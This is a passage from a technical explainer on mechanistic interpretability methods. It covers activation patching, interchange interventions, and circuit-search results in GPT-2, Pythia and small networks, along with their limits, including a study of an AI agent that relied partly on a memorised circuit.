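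*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that answers correctly on all four possible inputs but doesn't follow the proposed algorithm. The four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and the algorithm has two intermediate variables, so there are 32 interventions. The network agrees with the algorithm on 26 of them, an accuracy of 81.25%.

Even this figure overstates the agreement, because in eight of the 32 interventions the base and source are the same input and the swap changes nothing. *Causal Abstraction* notes that the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy on such pairs. In the other 24 interventions, the network agrees with the algorithm 18 times, or 75%.

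A low score rules out the algorithm only for the chosen activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that behaves perfectly but fails some interventions, and concludes that the algorithm doesn't abstract the network "under this alignment". The variable might be at another position, or spread over directions that don't match any single neuron. Distributed alignment search looks for those directions, which raises the score but may find a route that the model doesn't normally use.

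The analyst also chooses the pairs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate. The pointer task shows how much this choice can matter.

### The eager-or-lazy test, worked through

The eager and lazy algorithms give the same answers to all four versions of the pointer prompt, but they predict different results for two patches into the clean run, whose answer is 4.

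The first patch copies position 11, the "x" in "a = x", from the run with swapped values. The token there is the same in both runs. If the model is eager, position 11 holds 9 in the source run after the layer 2 lookup, and the final position will fetch that 9. If the model is lazy, position 11 never holds a digit, so the answer stays 4 whichever layer we patch.

The second patch copies the activation at the final position, 18, from the run with both swaps into the clean run. In the swapped run a points to y, and y is 4, so both runs output 4 before patching. In a lazy model, position 18 holds the name y by the end of layer 2, so the patched model looks up y in the clean prompt and outputs 9. In an eager model, position 18 holds only the information that a is the variable being queried at that point, so the output remains 4.

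| Patch applied after | Position 11 from values swapped: eager | Position 11 from values swapped: lazy | Position 18 from both swapped: eager | Position 18 from both swapped: lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Layer 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Layer 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

After layer 3, the first patch comes too late because the final position has already read position 11, and the second patch only inserts a 4 that has already been computed. In a real model, the steps may take more layers, and the 9 would appear over a range of them.

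The second patch is especially informative because neither unpatched run outputs 9, so copying a finished answer from the source run can't produce it. But a patch that merely disrupts the model's computation might, since 9 is the only other digit in the prompt. Adding a third chain, such as "z = 7, c = z", gives the disrupted model another wrong answer it could output. The result would then be convincing if the model output 9 nearly every time and 7 almost never.

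Each algorithm predicts a 9 in one of the two tests, and an analyst should look for that 9 rather than rely on the absence of the other algorithm's 9. Suppose the model resolves `a` eagerly but stores the result at the comma in position 12. Both patches would then give 4 at every layer, and someone who ran only the first would wrongly conclude that the model resolves `a` lazily.

With the patch after layer 2, interchange accuracy over all 16 ordered pairs of the four prompts would be 100% for the right algorithm, but the wrong one would still get 50%. If we test the lazy variable in an eager model, the patch at position 18 does nothing, which matches the lazy algorithm's prediction for the half of the pairs where `a` points to the same name in both prompts. Leaving out the pairs where the algorithm predicts no change lowers the wrong algorithm's score to zero.

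Worse, a bad choice of pairs can give 100% interchange accuracy to an algorithm that the model doesn't use. Suppose the analyst tests the eager variable using only the clean prompt and the version with swapped pointers, and patches position 11 after layer 1. In a lazy model, this patch replaces the name x with y. The digits are the same in both prompts, so the model then gives the source run's answer, as the eager algorithm predicts.

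### Models with known circuits

All these methods would be easier to trust if they gave the right result on models whose algorithm is known, such as Tracr's compiled models. The two Tracr circuits passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests, which is reassuring because it means the tests didn't reject correct circuits. We can't infer much from this about how the tests work in trained models, which are far less tidy.

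Even in a compiled model, the right circuit can depend on the type of ablation. One Tracr program computes, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". The only information its second attention layer needs directly from the input is each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling the edge from the input to this layer changes nothing, and the edge isn't part of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the positions, so the circuit must then include the edge.

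Conmy and colleagues compared three automated search methods with the zero-ablation circuit, and none recovered it perfectly. However, the methods used or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues compared edge-based versions of the methods with the resampling circuit, all three recovered it perfectly on both Tracr models tested. The methods' apparent failure was therefore partly due to a mismatch between two definitions of the circuit.

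A second approach is to train a network to carry out a chosen algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure* does this by applying interchange interventions during training and penalising the network when its output differs from the algorithm's. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, uses a stricter version that also trains the components outside the circuit to have no effect. Since these weights come from gradient descent, they should resemble those of ordinary models more than Tracr's do. Mueller and colleagues found that, in a model of this kind, exact patching of single edges ranked the circuit's edges worse than chance. However, these models are trained to implement a single algorithm, so a method that works on them may fail on a model that mixes several.

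### Predicting errors and new behaviour

An explanation should also predict the model's behavior on inputs that weren't used to find it, especially its mistakes. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then also repeating the other name should cause mistakes. They repeated it by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the sentence about the trip to the store and the one in which John gives something away.

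| Sentences | Logit difference | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence repeats the wrong name | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence repeats the right name | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The middle row is the control, and it shows that the extra sentence alone doesn't cause the errors. The result is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, but weaker evidence for the particular circuit, because any algorithm that looks for repeated names predicts the same errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. They also found that the inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their account doesn't cover.

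A test is more informative when rival algorithms predict different results. In the pointer task, we could assign x twice: "x = 4, a = x, x = 9, a =". An eager model has stored 4 for a before it reads the second assignment, so it should output 4. A lazy model looks up x only at the end and finds two matches, so it might output either 4 or 9. A model that regularly outputs 9 is therefore unlikely to be eager, but an output of 4 is consistent with both algorithms. This test doesn't require access to the model's activations, so it is easy to run alongside patching.

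Heimersheim and Nanda stress that activation patching gives no evidence about a model's behaviour outside the distribution of prompts the analyst used.

### AI agents that analyse circuits

Researchers have started to use language models for this work, and the results need to be checked. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. For each task, the agent received 20 prompts and a list of the components in a published circuit. It could patch activations, view attention patterns, and use the logit lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state into token probabilities. It ran experiments on each component in turn, averaging 14.2 tool calls, and described what the component does. Claude then grouped the components by function.

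Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's descriptions with published explanations of six circuits, including two for the Mary-and-John task. GPT-5 judged which published description each one matched. Agreement was fairly high, though rarely perfect. But a simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass, with no chance to test a hypothesis.

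Haklay and colleagues then looked more closely and found several reasons to discount the agreement:

- Claude had memorised the Mary-and-John circuit. When they asked about it directly, it listed the heads by number along with their functions, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit.
- Claude could guess some explanations that it didn't appear to remember. For a task that asks which object is in a box, it proposed an algorithm close to the published one. Researchers have described only a few kinds of heads, so a guess has a fair chance of being right.
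- Some published labels are doubtful. Earlier work had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. On 150 examples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head more accurately would lose points.

The memorisation was easy to miss. Claude didn't mention that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms.

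To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. If Claude had relied only on memory, the shuffled results should have made no difference. But accuracy fell sharply once they made up more than 70% of the mixture, so Claude was using the evidence. Below that level, accuracy hardly fell. Claude may have identified the pattern in the real results despite the noise, or it may have filled the gaps from memory, and this experiment can't tell us which.

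They also propose a measure that needs no published explanation. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's output. For each pair of heads, they swapped the query and key matrices, and separately the value and output matrices. They used the average change in the output as the distance between the two heads. A grouping scores higher, on a scale from −1 to 1, when heads are closer to their own group than to other groups. For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average.

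This measure can detect a poor grouping, and using memorised terms doesn't raise the score. On a task about coloured objects, the published groups scored only 0.02, no better than the one-pass system's. However, the measure tests only which heads belong together, so a group of interchangeable heads can still have the wrong description. Whether an agent or a person wrote the description, checking it requires interventions with predicted results, preferably on a model or task that isn't in the literature.

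### Claims and the evidence each requires

This table lists the claims from weakest to strongest. Each claim requires the evidence in its own row and in all the rows above it.

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| This component affects the answer on these prompts | A patching effect that is large compared with those of other components, on matched prompts |
| These components suffice for the task | Faithfulness with everything else ablated, at the level of edges and positions if the claim includes them; the type of ablation; the spread over prompts and the worst cases; a comparison with random circuits |
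| These are all the components the model uses, and no others | Small gaps between circuit and model even for the worst knockouts that a search can find; a measurable effect for each component |
| This activation holds this intermediate variable | High interchange accuracy on pairs where the algorithm predicts a changed answer, including some where the prediction differs from the answers of both runs; no sign that the patch works through unnatural activations |
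| The components carry out these steps in this order | Interchange interventions on every variable; path patching between the steps; causal scrubbing of the whole hypothesis; failed predictions for each rival algorithm on the list |
| The model solves this kind of problem with this algorithm | The same results on types of prompt that the analyst held out, reported separately for each number of steps; correct predictions of the model's errors |

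## Several circuits and algorithms that fit the same behaviour

Different explanations of a network's behaviour can pass the same tests. Counting them exactly is possible only when the network is small enough for a computer to check every candidate.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations:

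| Inputs A, B | A OR B | A AND B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm for computing XOR of two inputs, A and B, computes OR and AND, then returns 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then returns 1 if either is 1. Both algorithms give the same answers using different intermediate variables.

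Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. In the search that started from circuits, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without an error. They then listed every consistent way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 536 per circuit. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.25 count as 1, and AND if the cut-off is 0.75 instead.

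The researchers started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The tests therefore did not identify a unique algorithm or a unique location for it in this network.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 error-free circuits in its last few layers alone.

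These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. Two circuits that differ only by an unused connection are counted separately. XOR also has four possible inputs (apart from small amounts of noise), so a proposed variable has to fit only four cases. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. The two searches used different tests, so the totals don't measure how many explanations would pass both.

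### Two subgraphs of GPT-2 with few edges in common

Nobody can check every subgraph of a language model, but it is possible to search for one that differs from a subgraph already found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this by training masks. Each edge $e$ gets an adjustable number $l_e$, and $\sigma(l_e)$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the mask favours keeping it. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training minimises

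$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e).$$

The first term rewards correct answers, the second penalises large subgraphs, and the third pushes the rest of the model towards chance performance. The last term penalises edges in $R$, the subgraph found by an earlier search. Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model. Edges outside the mask contribute zero.

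On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, two masks gave these results:

| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the subgraph alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two subgraphs shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's 32,491 edges, so the overlap was about twice the chance level, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. It was this high even though training had penalised shared edges. Without the penalty, two searches from different starting points overlapped by 18.5%.

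Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 edges occurred in every subgraph. Chen and colleagues also found low overlaps on eight other tasks or task versions, and a similar pattern in Pythia-160M. They conclude that a model has many mechanisms for a task and that a search finds just one.

A and B overlap much more in components than in edges, sharing 64.2% of the components that either used. But each used around 70% of all components, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%. The shared components are therefore only weak evidence that the two subgraphs carry out the same steps.

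### Does the mask find a mechanism or build one?

Chen and colleagues argue that their result differs from self-repair, in which a backup takes over after an ablation, because both subgraphs are already active when the model runs normally. The accuracy figures above give a reason to doubt this, since removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model then does no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both subgraphs, or B works only when most of the model is switched off.

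The second possibility is serious because training a mask is a form of learning. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2020 that a mask alone can turn an image network with random weights into a good classifier. A mask over GPT-2 small has 32,491 on-or-off settings, and this task only requires making one name more likely than another. Setting the excluded edges to zero also gives every component an input it would never receive in a normal run.

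The smallest subgraph that Chen and colleagues found has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. On its own, this subgraph gets 86.7% of the sentences right. No edge reaches the head's query or keys, so its attention can't depend on the words and is presumably spread evenly over the sentence.

In the circuit of Wang and colleagues, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. If it attended evenly to the names, it would lower the repeated name's logit more because that name appears twice, so the right answer would have the higher logit. The subgraph would then solve the task by counting names, using a head that lowers the right answer's logit in the full model.

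These edges do seem to matter in the full model. Removing any one of them left the accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Random guessing would give 50%, so removing two edges must have pushed the model towards the wrong name.

When Chen and colleagues removed all three edges from subgraphs they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they excluded the edges from new searches, they found no subgraph above 80% accuracy. They still found accurate subgraphs without the three edges when they searched separately on sentences whose answer is the first name and sentences whose answer is the second. They take this as evidence that the edges are dispensable. But within each group, a subgraph could succeed by always copying the first name, or always the second, without detecting the repetition.

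How much the subgraphs vary also depends on the method. Stricter tests reduce the variation, but much of it remains. Chen and colleagues repeated the automated search ACDC, changing only the order in which it examined the heads within a layer. The runs shared 29% of their combined edges with resampled activations and 4% with zero ablation, which also produced circuits about six times larger. With a different method, which trains masks, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 34% when they had to match the model's full output distribution and 6% when they only had to favour the right name.

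A useful control would be to train masks of the same size for a behaviour the model doesn't have, such as outputting the repeated name. If those masks also reached 100%, the accuracy of A and B would be little evidence about how GPT-2 small normally finds the answer.

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that low-overlap circuits must exist. They assume that the components' effects on the logits add together. If there are more subsets of components than distinguishable total effects, some subsets must have nearly the same effect. With enough such subsets, two of them will share few components.

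This guarantee is weak for realistic datasets. In the proof, GPT-2 small has 156 removable parts (12 heads and an MLP in each of 12 layers), which gives fewer than $2^{156}$ subsets, or about $10^{47}$. If each prompt adds one logit difference with 1,000 distinguishable values, 16 prompts allow $10^{48}$ combinations, which is more than the number of subsets. The counting also shows only that two circuits behave like each other, and it is a separate assumption that they behave like the full model.

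### Different edges with the same function

Makou and colleagues avoided some of these problems by searching with resampled activations and by testing whether circuits could replace one another. Each prompt in their copying task contains five words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and the model must then give the target. All the words in a prompt are about equally common in the training data. They used four levels of word frequency and a mixture, with three samples of each, to find 15 circuits for each of five Pythia models, or 75 in total.

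Most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the search rather than from changing the words. Two circuits for the same word-frequency level overlapped by only 38.5% on average, and two circuits for different levels by 36.6%. The circuits looked specialised because, in the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, those for rarer words had more edges.

To test for specialisation, they began with a core of the edges that occurred in all five conditions. They then added the edges found for only one level and measured how much the accuracy rose, both on that level and on the others:

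$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average rise on the other conditions}}{\text{rise on the condition the edges came from}}$$

In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the edges' own level and by 0.733 on the others, which gives a transfer efficiency of 0.97. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01. Across the five models, transfer efficiency ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, so edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

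The core alone was often not enough. In the largest model it reached only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. But the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest.

Redundant routes can produce this pattern. Suppose a step can use either of two edges, and each search keeps one at random. The chance that five searches all keep the same edge is only 1 in 16, so neither edge is usually in the intersection. But one of the two always occurs in at least three of the five circuits. The intersection can therefore shrink, as it did to 11 edges after 20 searches by Chen and colleagues, even when every circuit carries out the step.

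Removing any one of the 75 circuits from its model lowered accuracy to 0.44% or less. If some of the alternatives were fully independent, removing one should have left another working. The circuits probably share parts that the task requires.

### How a loose test hides the differences

The redundancy is visible only if the test keeps exactly the edges that the search selected. Makou and colleagues call this edge-level evaluation. Their looser test, source-level evaluation, also keeps the other outgoing edges of the circuit's components. If a circuit contains one edge from each of 20 heads, and each head has 100 outgoing edges, an edge-level test keeps 20 edges and a source-level test keeps 2,000.

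In the largest model, the core's accuracy was about 0.12 at the edge level and 0.85 higher at the source level. An analyst who used only the looser, source-level test would have concluded that the core was nearly sufficient and missed the alternative routes outside it. In the smallest model, the difference between the two levels was 0.22.

### A control with two real mechanisms

To check that the transfer test could detect circuits that were not interchangeable, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the query token and return the token that followed it. After the other cue, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

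Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads impaired only copying and ablating MLPs impaired only the memorised answers, so these models used different parts for the two rules. The researchers then ran their whole procedure on these six.

| | Same rule, repeated searches | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in edges | 79% | 21% |
| Transfer | Accuracy almost unchanged (ratio 0.999) | Efficiency of −0.06 |

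The test can therefore detect different mechanisms, but this case is easy because one rule depends on heads and the other on MLPs. The eager and lazy algorithms for the pointer task would both use heads and differ mainly in the position at which a step takes place. Makou and colleagues made a single decision about each edge for all positions, and say that specialisation at particular positions is outside the scope of their study.

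Their interchange interventions are also compatible with different steps. They copied the residual stream at the final position between prompts with different word frequencies, and in all but the smallest model the answer followed the source run at least 94% of the time. The best results came from late layers, such as layer 11 of 12 or layer 21 of 24. By then the stream may already hold the finished answer, so copying it would work however the model had computed it.

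The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained more of the alternative edges, which may explain the difference. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement found transfer efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99 but not the same asymmetry.

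Different circuits can also accompany differences in accuracy. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compared edge scores in Gemma-2-2B for additions with one to eight digits in each number. The scores fell into about five groups, and additions with the longer number first were in a different group from additions with the shorter number first. Swapping the order sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. This makes it more plausible that the model treats the two orders differently, and a transfer test could check whether it uses different steps for them.

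### Similar networks with different algorithms

The circuits described so far could mostly be doing the same computation by different routes. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found networks that used different algorithms to compute the same function. They trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 6 = 3. The networks placed the numbers around a circle, with number $a$ at the angle $wa$ for some fixed $w$.

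The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplying values from the two numbers, as in

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The Pizza algorithm instead adds the two points as vectors:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa + \cos wb\\ \sin wa + \sin wb\end{pmatrix} = 2\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos(w(a+b)/2)\\ \sin(w(a+b)/2)\end{pmatrix}$$

The sum of the two vectors lies on the line through the circle's centre and the point halfway between the two numbers, and doubling its angle gives the answer. For 9 and 6, the halfway point is 7.5, and doubling it gives 15, which is 3 on the clock. But 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so their vectors cancel and leave no direction to double. The networks avoided this problem by using several circles with different values of $w$, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

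Both algorithms can give the right answer every time, but their logits differ. On a single circle, the Clock algorithm gives the correct answer the same logit for every pair of numbers with the same sum, while the Pizza algorithm gives it a lower logit when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Zhong and colleagues used such differences to classify their networks. Small changes in the architecture or the starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks used both in parallel.

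A correct explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another trained on the same data. This differs from the problem Méloux and colleagues found, because researchers can tell the Clock and Pizza algorithms apart with a measurement once they have thought of both.

### Alignment maps that do the computing

Interchange accuracy depends on a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this map can be any function, any network can be matched to any algorithm for its task, under fairly mild assumptions.

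Suppose every prompt produces a different activation in the network, and each possible answer follows from at least one activation. An unrestricted map can identify the prompt from its activation and look up the value that the algorithm would assign to each variable. When the analyst changes one of those values, the map, rather than the network, computes the answer the algorithm would give, then returns an activation that makes the network produce that answer. The intervention therefore succeeds every time.

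Sutter and colleagues confirmed this using language models with random weights. These models couldn't do the Mary-and-John task, but they reached 100% interchange accuracy on it when the maps were flexible enough.

The natural reply is to restrict the maps. Distributed alignment search, for instance, allows only rotations of the activation, which can't look up answers in a table. Sutter and colleagues accept that a restriction is necessary but point out that it assumes something about how models store information. A linear map will miss a variable that the model stores in a nonlinear form, and there is no agreed rule for how complicated a map may be.

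An analyst can run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search does nearly as well there, the map is too flexible. Passing this control makes a high score more convincing, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is unique. The 159 mappings for XOR only assigned ranges of neuron activations to the values 0 and 1, yet they supported two algorithms.

### Stability across training and scale

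In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that small changes in training do not always produce a new algorithm, so studying a single model in detail can be worthwhile. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. For each task, they kept the smallest circuit they could find that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance.

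Models of different sizes developed the relevant types of heads after similar amounts of training. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, at or just before the time the models could do the Mary-and-John task. Later in training, some heads lost their function, but the models' performance remained stable. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the algorithm for the Mary-and-John task stayed the same while different heads took over its steps. They found a similar algorithm in models of very different sizes, although larger models had larger circuits.

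This is encouraging evidence that a description in terms of steps can stay accurate even when the list of heads changes. The evidence is limited because they scored heads only for functions that earlier studies had described, so they would not have noticed a model that used an unfamiliar kind of head. The Pythia models also have similar architectures and training data, so they test the effects of size and training time better than the effects of the design changes that Zhong and colleagues studied.

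The same type of head can affect the answer differently in different models. Copy suppression heads, which lower the logits of words that have already occurred, made the right answer less likely in GPT-2 small. In the Pythia models they helped, because they mostly lowered the logit of the repeated name.

### What an analyst can still claim

Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same behaviour depends partly on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that several may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a model. Physicists accept this in mechanics, where two formulations with different basic quantities give the same predictions. But if an analyst claims that a model stores a certain value before using it, a rival explanation with different internal steps contradicts that claim.

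The claim that a circuit is the only one for a task is the hardest to defend. The results of Makou and colleagues support the weaker claim that a set of edges is sufficient under a specified type of ablation and that repeated searches usually select certain edges. A single search can't show which of its edges have substitutes. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs select.

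Claims about intermediate variables and the order of steps can still hold when the circuit changes, if the analyst tests the variable and not one head. In the pointer task, suppose either of two heads in a lazy model can bring the name x to position 18. Patching one head may have little effect, and two searches may select different heads. Patching the residual stream at position 18 replaces what both heads wrote, so the answer should change as the lazy algorithm predicts, regardless of which head a search selects.

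Such a claim still depends on which alternative algorithms the analyst has considered. The two XOR algorithms passed the same interventions, and a shortcut that nobody has thought of could also pass the interventions used to test an algorithm in a language model. If the eager and lazy algorithms predict different answers under an intervention, the result can rule out one of them, but it can't rule out every other algorithm that would produce the same result.
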